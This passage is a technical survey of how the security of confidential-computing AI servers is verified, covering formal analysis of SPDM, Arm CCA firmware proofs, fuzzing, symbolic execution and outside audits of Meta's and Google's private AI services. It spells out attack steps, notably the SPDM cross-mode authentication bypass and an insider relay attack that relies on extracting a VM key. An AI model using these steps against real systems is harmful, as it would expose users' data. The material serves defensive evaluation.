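Tamarin looks for a counterexample, in this case a message that was accepted but never sent beforehand. It works backwards from the acceptance and searches for steps that could have produced each message. If every possibility leads to a contradiction, the property holds for all message orders and any number of sessions. Otherwise, Tamarin either produces an attack or fails to finish. ProVerif simplifies the problem further, so it sometimes reports an attack that isn't possible.

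The choice of property matters as much as the search. In the example, R does not appear in the Sent event, so the property still holds if D produced its report for someone else. It would also hold in the attack where machine B presents a genuine report from machine A's GPU. To find that attack, the modeller would have to add a property requiring the GPU and the confidential VM to be connected.

Verification can miss a flaw if the model is incomplete, even when the property being checked is right. *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* covers Intel TDX and its Arm counterpart from key installation through initialisation to attestation. The analysis found violations of integrity, freshness and secrecy under Intel's stated trusted computing base. Earlier models could not have revealed these violations because they left out initialisation.

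The rules that model cryptography can also assume stronger security than real systems provide. *Hash Gone Bad* (Cheval, Cremers and colleagues) reports that analyses typically assume perfect hash functions, although most widely used ones are far from perfect. Analyses that make this assumption will miss attacks that depend on the imperfections.

### What the first analysis of SPDM proved

NVIDIA's driver and GPU use SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF, to agree on session keys. SPDM borrows ideas from TLS 1.3 but handles messages so differently that proofs about TLS do not apply to it. Cremers, Dax and Naska built the first formal models of version 1.2 in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*. Until then, the only public security analysis was a three-page section of a white paper.

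The work took 6 to 7 person-months. The researchers had to extract the protocol's behaviour from almost 200 pages of prose, compare it with an incomplete reference implementation, and ask people at Intel about ambiguities. Two devices can open an SPDM session in three modes: with certificates, with pre-installed public keys, or with a pre-installed shared secret. Tamarin could not handle all of this at once, so the researchers split it into four models.

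| Model | What Tamarin proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation outside a session | The device is authentic | 3 s |
| | Its measurements are authentic and unaltered | 6 s |
| Session with certificates | The device is authentic | 53 s |
| | Both sides are authentic, if the device asks for this | 91 s |
| | The handshake key is secret | 249 s |
| Session with installed public keys | Both sides are authentic | 33 s |
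| | The handshake key is secret | 18 s |
| Session with an installed shared secret | Both sides are authentic | 13 s |
| | The handshake key is secret | 10 s |

The times are short because the researchers had already done the difficult part, though the machine also had 756 GB of memory. Forward secrecy protects earlier traffic if an attacker later obtains a key. The researchers could prove it only in a restricted model where each party could take each step only once per session. In the certificate mode, secrecy holds for the requester but not always for the device, because the device may not check who the requester is.

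Cremers and colleagues also identified weaknesses in the design. SPDM authenticates keys but cannot check that a key belongs to a particular piece of hardware. Each side contributes only two bytes, or 65,536 possible values, to the session identifier. In the shared-secret mode, the device may omit its random number, so an attacker could replay old messages once an identifier recurs. Manufacturers may also add their own requests with few restrictions. A request that reused the protocol's secrets could undo the proven guarantees, and the models include no such requests.

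The researchers warned that separate models could not reveal attacks that combine messages from different modes. Analysing the whole protocol seemed "beyond reach of any existing methodology" at the time.

### The attack between modes

The same three researchers later managed a combined analysis, *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025). Tamarin found an attack that completely breaks authentication in the shared-secret mode. The researchers carried it out against SPDM's reference implementation, and DMTF gave it a severity of 9 out of 10. According to the public record, CVE-2023-31127, the attacker starts a session in one mode and finishes it in another:

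1. The attacker contacts a device that supports both the certificate mode and the shared-secret mode, and starts a session in the certificate mode. The attacker needs no certificate for this step.
2. The two sides perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange and derive the same handshake keys. The attacker knows these keys because they took part in the exchange.
3. The attacker sends the finishing message of the shared-secret mode, with an authentication code calculated from the handshake keys.
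4. The device finds that the code is correct and accepts the session, although the attacker has neither signed anything nor shown any knowledge of the shared secret.

In the shared-secret mode, a correct code in the finishing message shows that the requester knows the secret, because the handshake keys depend on it. In the certificate mode, the keys come from the Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the requester proves its identity with a signature. The attack combines the certificate mode's keys with the shared-secret mode's finishing message, so the device checks neither knowledge of the secret nor a signature.

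The earlier proofs were correct, but they covered each mode separately, and neither model contained this path. The certificate model had no rule for the shared-secret finishing message, and the shared-secret model had no rule for starting with certificates. The device accepted a valid message without checking which kind of session it belonged to, because the protocol did not bind the two.

The fix makes the device remember how a session began and reject a finishing message from a different mode. The researchers proved that the whole repaired protocol allows no such attacks, and DMTF adopted the change in the standard and the reference implementation. The attack targets the responding device, which in an AI server is the GPU, so an attacker would impersonate the driver. No demonstration against an NVIDIA GPU turned up, and the H100 would be vulnerable only if it accepted both modes and lacked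 the check.

Separate protocols can interfere in the same way. Blot, Dreier and Lafourcade, in *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols*, note that analysts usually study a protocol as if it were alone on the network, but in practice it may share keys with others. An AI server runs SPDM, attestation and TLS together, and each depends on the result of another.

### The proof of Arm's firmware

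Protocol analysis assumes that each device follows the protocol. Showing that a device does so requires examining its code. The leading example in confidential computing is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), Arm's equivalent of TDX and SEV-SNP. CCA calls a confidential VM a "Realm".

CCA's hardware has a simple task. It keeps a table of which "world" each 4 KB block of memory belongs to and checks every access against it, including accesses by devices. Firmware makes the more complicated decisions. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) manages the Realms, and a second program, here called the root monitor, controls the hardware table. For example, this is how the hypervisor gives a block of memory to the Realm world:

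1. The hypervisor asks the RMM to take the block.
2. The RMM checks its own records to make sure the block is not already in the Realm world, then passes the request to the root monitor.
3. The root monitor checks that the block belongs to the normal world and changes the hardware table.
4. The RMM records the change.

If a check fails, the firmware returns an error. Each step is simple, but several processor cores may handle such requests at once, and the hardware may reorder their memory accesses.

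*Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) verifies an early prototype of both programs using Coq, software that checks every step of a proof. The paper proves that the C and assembly code follows its specification, and then that the specification behaves like an ideal machine in which each Realm's private data is in physically separate memory and leaves only through declared channels. It does not use ordinary noninterference because the hypervisor is allowed to take memory back from a Realm, which can affect what the Realm does.

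The only Coq specification a reader has to trust is the about 200 lines that describe the ideal machine, because Coq checks everything between them and the code. This makes the claim unusually easy to inspect. But the proof also assumes that the hardware works as described. No CCA hardware was available at the time, so the team ran the firmware on Arm's simulator. The threat model also excludes side channels and physical attacks, including probing and replaying memory traffic.

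These assumptions matter if the operator is the suspected attacker. The RMM keeps unused blocks in the Realm world zeroed so that no data leaks when they are reused. If an attacker could adapt the DDRop interposer to an Arm server and make the memory module discard the write that clears a block, the old data would remain even though the firmware executed exactly the instructions that Li's team verified. Nobody has demonstrated this on CCA, but DDRop exploited a similar assumption in Intel's TDX module. A proof of the firmware in AMD's secure processor could likewise have missed Fabricked if it had assumed that every write reaches memory.

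VeriGu's public code repository, *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, contains the proofs, so anyone can recheck them by compiling them. However, they apply to the prototype. Columbia Engineering's *New Computing Architecture Protects Sensitive Private Data* says that proofs have to be adapted when software changes and that the team was working on faster ways to verify updates.

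### A second opinion from a model checker

Arm also uses a cheaper method that engineers can repeat after each change. A bounded model checker translates a program into a logical formula, following each loop up to a fixed number of rounds, and asks a solver whether any input can violate a given rule. Arm generates the rules automatically from a machine-readable specification of the RMM. One of them, for the command that copies data into a Realm, is roughly:

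source address not aligned to a block ⇒ result = "input error"

The checker leaves the address and the machine's starting state unspecified, so one run covers all possible values. Arm's engineers were building these checks into their development process using a tool called CBMC and had already confirmed and fixed several faults.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, ran a second tool, ESBMC, on eight RMM commands. The tools agreed on five and disagreed on three:

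| Command | Violations found by ESBMC | Violations found by CBMC |
|---|---|---|
| Activate a Realm | 3 | None |
| Destroy a Realm | 17 | 1 |
| Remove data from a Realm | At least 26 | 22 |

ESBMC found 23 violations that CBMC had missed. One fault can break several rules, so the firmware may have had fewer than 23 additional bugs. When Wu and colleagues published, they had confirmed only one case, which involved converting a memory address to an integer, and Arm's developers had already prepared a fix for it. But the disagreement between the tools also exposed a bug in CBMC's memory model, which a CBMC developer confirmed. CBMC had reported that the Realm activation command was safe, so a clean result from one tool is weaker evidence than it appears.

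Wu's group checked a draft of Arm's open-source implementation, not the verified prototype, so these results do not contradict Li's proof. The two methods also cover different risks. Li's proof covers several cores working at once, whereas the model checker examined one command at a time, and Wu's group left errors caused by interactions between parallel threads for future work.

### Joining proofs from different layers

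Li's team connected the code to its specification through 43 layers. Each layer hides some detail of the one below it, such as how the firmware locks a table. The structure looks like this:

code ⊑ L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊑ … ⊑ specification

The symbol ⊑ denotes refinement, which means the right side allows everything the left side can do. Engineers can prove each link in the chain separately, and if every link holds, the whole chain holds. Refinement alone doesn't preserve secrecy, so the comparison with the ideal machine is necessary.

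The same approach could in principle join components from different companies if each supplier stated its assumptions and guarantees as a contract. For the command queue between NVIDIA's driver and the GPU, the driver's contract might guarantee that the driver places commands in the queue in the right order. The GPU's contract might guarantee that the GPU executes the commands between the read and write pointers, assuming that only the driver and the GPU can move those pointers. Joining the two contracts would require proving that assumption, and the proof would fail because the host can also move the pointers. The failed proof would have revealed the flaw that Gu's group discovered by inspecting memory, and the engineers would then have had to protect the pointers or prove that the GPU rejects commands that arrive out of order.

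No published proof that joins a confidential VM, a GPU and model-serving software turned up. The existing work covers smaller sections:

- Verismo, a security module that runs inside confidential VMs on AMD processors, has verified code, but its proof relies on a model of the processor.
- *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) concerns SEV, the AMD technology from which SEV-SNP developed.
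- *Sockeye* (2025) uses manufacturers' reference manuals to find bugs in the way a platform is configured or to prove that the configuration is sound. This is the kind of analysis that might reveal a flaw like Fabricked, provided the manual describes the routing rules correctly.
- The proof of Data Center Execution Assurance covers the link between a confidential VM and its data centre but leaves out the GPU.

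The proof for Arm's CCA is the most complete, but it does not extend to the GPU either. *RealmEye* (2026), a study of monitoring for Realms, notes that AI workloads increasingly rely on accelerators that CCA does not natively cover.

Even if every component had a proof, the proofs might not fit together. A Tamarin proof of SPDM assumes that a device keeps its private key secret. A firmware proof would have to establish this, but it would do so in terms of memory and registers, and for a different tool. Somebody would have to show that the two statements mean the same thing, and a mistake in that step would be another interface flaw. Chong and colleagues listed the incompatibility of tools, proofs and specifications among the field's open problems in 2016.

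### Parts with no public specification

A modeller outside the company often can't start, because important parts of an AI server have no public description detailed enough to model from.

| Part | What is public | What a modeller would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's GPU firmware | White papers, patents and part of the driver's source code | What the GPU does when the host moves a queue pointer |
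| The closed part of the CUDA driver | Its calls to the encryption library, as Gu's group recorded them | Whether it encrypts launch settings and arguments |
| AMD's Infinity Fabric | Parts of its configuration | Why device rules override memory rules for the secure processor |
| Intel's checks on the boot firmware | Their general purpose | Which faulty configurations they would accept |
| Manufacturers' own SPDM requests | The general message format | Whether any of them reuse the protocol's secrets |
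| vLLM, SGLang and Triton | Most or all of the source code | What the programs are meant to guarantee about prompts |

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by reverse engineering, as Gu's group did, but a proof based on a wrong guess would not apply to the real GPU. Suppliers could do the work themselves, or give independent researchers access under confidentiality rules like those the smart-card laboratories use. Unless the supplier published the model, customers would then have to trust the supplier's or the researchers' account of it.

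For the serving software, the difficulty is instead specifying what the code should do. Anyone can read vLLM's code, but before proving anything about it, someone would have to decide, for example, whether an error message may ever contain part of a prompt, and whether one customer's cached text may affect another's response time. Verification would have exposed the leaked name in Triton only if the specification had listed that name as secret.

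## Testing and outside review of component boundaries

A proof requires a specification, and much of an AI server has none that outsiders can read. They can still test the server if they have its code or a running system. A tester can feed it hostile input, record what its parts send one another, or hire someone to attack it. However, a test covers only the inputs and conditions tried.

### Fuzzing with a hostile host

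Fuzzing runs a program many times with automatically varied input and checks for crashes. To test the boundary of a confidential VM, a fuzzer varies the input that the host controls, such as data from virtual devices. The hypervisor simulates the VM's network card and disk, and most guest drivers were written when the hypervisor was trusted.

Suppose a network driver reserves 2,000 bytes for a packet, reads the packet's length from the device, and copies that many bytes. A device that works correctly never reports more than 2,000, but a malicious device can report 60,000, and the copy then overwrites whatever is stored after the reserved space.

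*VIA* (2021) describes a fuzzer for faults of this kind. It tests a driver as follows:

1. VIA loads the driver into an ordinary program, together with a version of Linux that works as a library. It doesn't have to start a virtual machine for each test.
2. It connects the driver to a simulated device. It supports three kinds of device interface, including VirtIO, which is designed for virtual machines.
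3. A small test program makes the driver do something, such as start up.
4. Whenever the driver reads from the device, VIA supplies altered data. It also sends interrupts at chosen moments and shortens the driver's waiting times.
5. VIA notes which parts of the driver ran, and bases new inputs on those that reached new code.

VIA's developers tested 22 drivers from a pre-release version of Linux 5.10, which came out in 2020, and found 50 bugs. These results are old, so they are weak evidence of how many such bugs remain in current kernels. But they show that drivers were commonly written on the assumption that devices would not be malicious.

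VIA executed about 570 runs per second. If a flaw appears only when a 32-bit field has one particular value, random guessing would need about 4.3 billion runs on average, or 87 days at that speed. Fuzzers can find such values sooner, but conditions that involve several messages remain difficult. Fuzzers also detect only flaws that produce a visible symptom, so they would miss a driver that gives the host a secret without crashing, or a client that accepts genuine evidence from the wrong machine.

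When Intel prepared Linux to run as a TDX guest, its engineers searched the kernel for places that read data from the host, reviewed them, and fuzzed the code that used the data. They also blocked devices that a TDX guest does not need, which leaves less code to test.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), Trail of Bits' full report on WhatsApp's AI service, recommends that Meta adopt one of Intel's measures. Intel's version of the kernel lets the guest use only a short list of I/O ports, which are numbered channels to devices. Meta's VM had no such list and exposed interfaces including one through which the hypervisor can pass files to the guest.

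In their demonstration, the auditors wrote data from the hypervisor to a memory address they chose inside the VM. They ran part of the attack from inside the VM because that was easier, so they demonstrated a risk, not a complete break-in by the host. They rated the flaw as medium severity, and Meta fixed it.

### Symbolic execution of enclave interfaces

Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which conditions lead to each path through the code. A solver then searches for values that meet those conditions and cause harm. Researchers have applied this technique mainly to enclaves under Intel's SGX, the older technology that isolates a single process. An enclave shares its address space with the untrusted program around it, and the two exchange data through pointers (memory addresses).

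For example, suppose an enclave occupies addresses 1000 to 1999, and the host asks it to write *n* bytes of results starting at address *p*. The enclave checks that *p* is below 1000 and then starts writing. The tool asks the solver whether the write can still reach the enclave:

p < 1000 and p + n > 1000

One solution is *p* = 900 and *n* = 200, which overwrites enclave addresses 1000 to 1099. The enclave should have checked the whole range by requiring *p* + *n* ≤ 1000. A fuzzer might also find this fault, but the solver can derive it from the code without trial and error.

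*TeeRex* (2020) presents the first analysis tool of this kind for SGX and focuses on pointers that the host passes in. *Guardian* (2021) checks a broader rule by testing whether the finished program is an "orderly" enclave, which it defines as one that follows certain restrictions in each phase of its execution.

*Pandora* (Alder, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to shielding runtimes, the layer of code that checks what enters and leaves an enclave. The tool simulates SGX instructions and the enclave's memory, and tracks which values an attacker can influence. Separate plugins look for particular kinds of flaw. Pandora found 200 new and 69 known vulnerable places in the code of 11 runtimes. One bug can account for several such places, so these numbers can't be compared directly with VIA's 50 bugs. A fault in a runtime is especially serious because it can affect every enclave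 that uses it.

The plugins can find only the kinds of flaw their developers thought of. *SymGX* (2023) reports that earlier tools looked for conventional memory errors in calls into the enclave and overlooked flaws in pointers that cross the boundary. The number of paths also doubles with each independent yes-or-no decision. A program with 30 such decisions has more than a billion paths, so a tool has to limit its search or examine a small piece of code.

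A shielding runtime is small enough for symbolic validation to be useful, but a confidential VM contains a whole operating system. *Principled Symbolic Validation of Enclaves on Low-End Microcontrollers* (Goossens and Van Bulck, 2025) extended Pandora to smaller devices, not to confidential VMs. The SGX work still matters to an AI service that uses TDX, because an SGX enclave outside the VM signs the processor's attestation evidence, as CENSUS describes.

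### Recording what crosses the boundary

Testers can also add code, called instrumentation, that records the messages between components. Gu's group used it to find the exposed queue pointers between the confidential VM and the GPU. Instrumentation can reveal a flaw that doesn't cause a crash, but somebody has to recognise that a value should not be visible. It also covers only the operations that ran during the test and the software that the testers could modify, which in Gu's study excluded the closed part of the CUDA driver.

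CENSUS checked whether a VM's attestation evidence matched its software. It combined the kernel, startup files and command line from an Ubuntu 24.04 image into one file and booted it on Google Cloud. It then used the VM's event log to calculate what the measurement registers should contain.

Several registers matched CENSUS's predictions, including one that CENSUS singles out as an exact match. CENSUS did not predict the contents of another register because they vary with events during startup. Google's tool reproduced the measurement of the VM's firmware. A customer can therefore calculate many of the reference values.

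### What Trail of Bits examined at Meta

Outside reviewers can combine these methods and compare the results with what the provider promises. Six Trail of Bits consultants reviewed Meta's Private Processing from 3 to 28 February 2025, spending two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. Meta gave them source code, documentation and access to deployed machines. They tested the VMs with genuine and altered hypervisors, disk images and startup files, and fuzzed the interfaces between host and VM.

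The audit produced 28 findings, eight of them high-severity. By the final report in August 2025, Meta had fully resolved 16, including six of the high-severity ones. It had partly resolved the other two, which were that clients did not check that a processor belonged to Meta and that outsiders could not reproduce the VM images.

Several findings are about identity:

- **Processors.** Clients accepted evidence from any genuine AMD processor. Signing keys extracted from some processors were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips, so an attacker didn't need to extract a key. Meta's log of authorised machines is its response to this finding.
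- **Transparency logs.** Clients did not check which of Cloudflare's logs a proof came from. A Meta engineer could have registered a malicious VM image in an unmonitored test log, and phones would have accepted it.
- **Types of VM.** The VM that receives requests could be misled into sending one to a genuine VM with a different job.
- **GPUs.** The VMs that ran the language models did not verify their GPUs' attestation. Meta fixed this, but the GPU attestation system was still unfinished during the audit, so Hess and colleagues recommended a separate review of it.

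Another finding shows why it helps to run the system as well as read its configuration. Before Meta's service starts, the VM is supposed to check files such as the model's weights against a transparency log. The configuration required this check to succeed, but the tool that built the VM image ignored that requirement. When the auditors altered a file so that it no longer matched its expected hash, the check failed and printed an error, but the service still started. The example in NVIDIA's deployment template lacks this kind of negative test.

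The auditors also found that SEV-SNP's threat model does not cover advanced physical attacks, although Meta wanted the service to withstand insiders with physical access. They recommended tamper-evident servers and records of who had handled each processor. The TEE.fail attack, which became public about two months after the final report, showed that this warning was justified.

Trail of Bits did not attempt physical attacks or analyse physical side channels. It also excluded AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers and Cloudflare's monitoring software, and did not fully analyse the open-source software that runs the language models.

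NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes the firm's separate 115-person-day review of the same service. The consultants mainly read source code and did some testing in development environments. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 findings from NCC Group, which brings the total for the two reviews to 49. Some findings may overlap, so there may be fewer separate flaws.

### The relay attack that remained

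The auditors did not use formal methods, and Sardar sees their failure to find the relay attacks as evidence for such methods. But the audit report shows that they did find a closely related attack, which suggests a more complicated explanation.

In the version they examined, the VM's evidence contained a hash of its public key but no random value from the client. Hess and colleagues describe how an insider could exploit this:

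1. The insider buys an AMD processor and starts Meta's genuine VM image on it.
2. They extract the VM's private key by attacking the processor's memory.
3. They put the key and the matching evidence on an ordinary machine inside Meta's network.
4. That machine connects to the user's phone on one side and Meta's real service on the other. It records the messages in plaintext as it passes them on.

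This is a form of relay attack, and the auditors rated the flaw as high severity. They told Meta to generate new evidence for each session and include a random value from the client in it, and Meta did so.

The auditors found one version of the attack, and the fix they recommended stops an attacker from reusing one stolen key for weeks. It leaves a more difficult version possible, in which the attacker obtains the new key while the phone is connecting.

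Trail of Bits also had little time to examine the repaired protocol. It spent five engineer-days checking Meta's fixes across the whole audit. The main review, including the two weeks on design, took place before Meta added the random value.

The threat model may explain part of the gap. It included an insider who redirects traffic within Meta's network, which a relay attack requires, but excluded specialised fault injection and physical side-channel attacks on production machines in Meta's data centres. Those are two ways to steal a key during a connection. A software flaw that leaked the key would still have been in scope, so the exclusions don't fully explain the gap.

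A formal analysis depends on the same choices, since ProVerif can find the remaining attack only if the modeller lets the attacker learn the VM's private key. The auditors had already considered a stolen key, so they could have modelled one and tested their proposed fix before recommending it.

The lack of formal methods is therefore a plausible cause, but so are the short fix review and the limits of the threat model, and one case isn't enough to tell them apart. Better evidence would come from comparing two teams with the same scope and time, only one of which used a protocol-analysis tool, but no such comparison turned up.

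### NCC Group on Google's Private AI Compute

Reviewers can also find missing links between messages by reading a protocol's design and code. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a weakness in Google's service for AI requests from phones. The service's Oak Session library encrypts connections and ties attestation to them, but it did not record and verify a complete transcript of the protocol's messages. Without one, the two sides may not notice that an attacker has altered or substituted a message.

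NCC Group rated the finding as low risk and did not determine whether it was exploitable. Google was working on a fix. The finding is less specific than the relay attack that Sardar and colleagues modelled, but it weakens the claim that people would notice such a problem only through formal methods.

NCC Group's consultants also describe a fragile function in the same library, which checks that each piece of verified evidence belongs to the current session. If no evidence has passed verification, the function has nothing to check and reports success. Other parts of the program should prevent this, so the consultants listed it as an observation rather than a vulnerability. Cocos AI's client had a similar problem when it accepted evidence with an empty session value.

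| | Trail of Bits on Meta | NCC Group on Google |
|---|---|---|
| Main work | February 2025 | April to September 2025 |
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days on fixes | 100 person-days, including 15 on the public summary |
| Scope | Design, infrastructure, phone apps and server code | Architecture, attested connections and selected components |
| Important exclusions | Physical attacks, AMD and NVIDIA firmware | The AMD SEV-SNP platform, phone apps |
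| Most serious findings | Eight rated high, including code injection by the host | Timing leaks, denial of service and the incomplete transcript |

Readers can't tell which service is safer from the severity of the findings, because the firms examined different parts. Trail of Bits attacked the boundary between the host and the confidential VM, whereas NCC Group excluded the platform that boundary depends on. NCC Group also didn't review the code of ALTS, the protocol that protects traffic between Google's servers. It checked only whether the service used ALTS correctly.

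The architecture also gives Google more power than one might expect from the phrase "confidential computing". The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software, without checking the server's attestation evidence itself. A Google service called Keystore holds the private key and decrypts data only for a server with a signed token from Borg Prime, Google's central system for managing tasks. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's evidence.

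Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee, but that user data could be exposed if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so", for example by making Borg Prime approve an altered server. They consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that run the models. A customer who needs protection from Google as a company would therefore need a different service, even if NCC Group had found no bugs.

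NCC Group could not verify some claims directly. Google says it disabled crash dumps, which are copies of a program's memory saved when it fails. The consultants lacked permission to use the deployment system, so they watched over a shared screen while Google employees crashed three programs. None of the crashes produced a dump, but the crash tool showed the programs' error output, which could contain user data if anything wrote it there. Google replied that automatic redaction removes such data. The consultants also had to rely on Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data.

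Google says an external auditor validated that the system's design "meets strict privacy and security guidelines". NCC Group's positive overall judgement supports this claim about the design, but its review does not establish that the AMD platform or Google's chips are secure. NCC Group recommended dynamic tests to confirm that the controls work as designed.

Reviews also have to be repeated as services change. NCC Group tested a newer version of Confidential Space, Google's system for running sensitive workloads in isolation, after Google added TDX and Intel's attestation service. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* on that project, the consultants mainly tested the running system in a production environment. A list of audits on the page for Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025) includes a review of Private AI Compute's secure server-side memory, dated September 2026.

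### Flaws found and missed by each method

For each of the four kinds of interface flaw, the table shows reported cases found by the methods in this section and by the protocol analysis described earlier. A dash means we found no reported case, though the method may still be able to find such a flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Fuzzing | Symbolic execution of code | Recording traffic | Outside review | Protocol analysis |
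|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet assumption | Found: drivers that trusted data from the host | Found: unchecked pointers from the host. Missed by earlier tools: some pointers that cross the boundary | – | Found: unsafe environment variables and hardware tables in WhatsApp's VMs | – |
| Missing binding of identity | – | – | – | Found: evidence not tied to Meta's machines. Missed: the relay attack that remained after the fix | Found: relay attacks on attested TLS. Missed when analysed separately: the attack between SPDM's modes |
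| Unprotected metadata or state | – | – | Found: exposed queue pointers between the VM and GPU | Found: message lengths visible in Meta's and Google's services | – |
| Mismatched threat models | – | – | – | Found: Meta's promise to resist physical attacks that SEV-SNP excludes | – |
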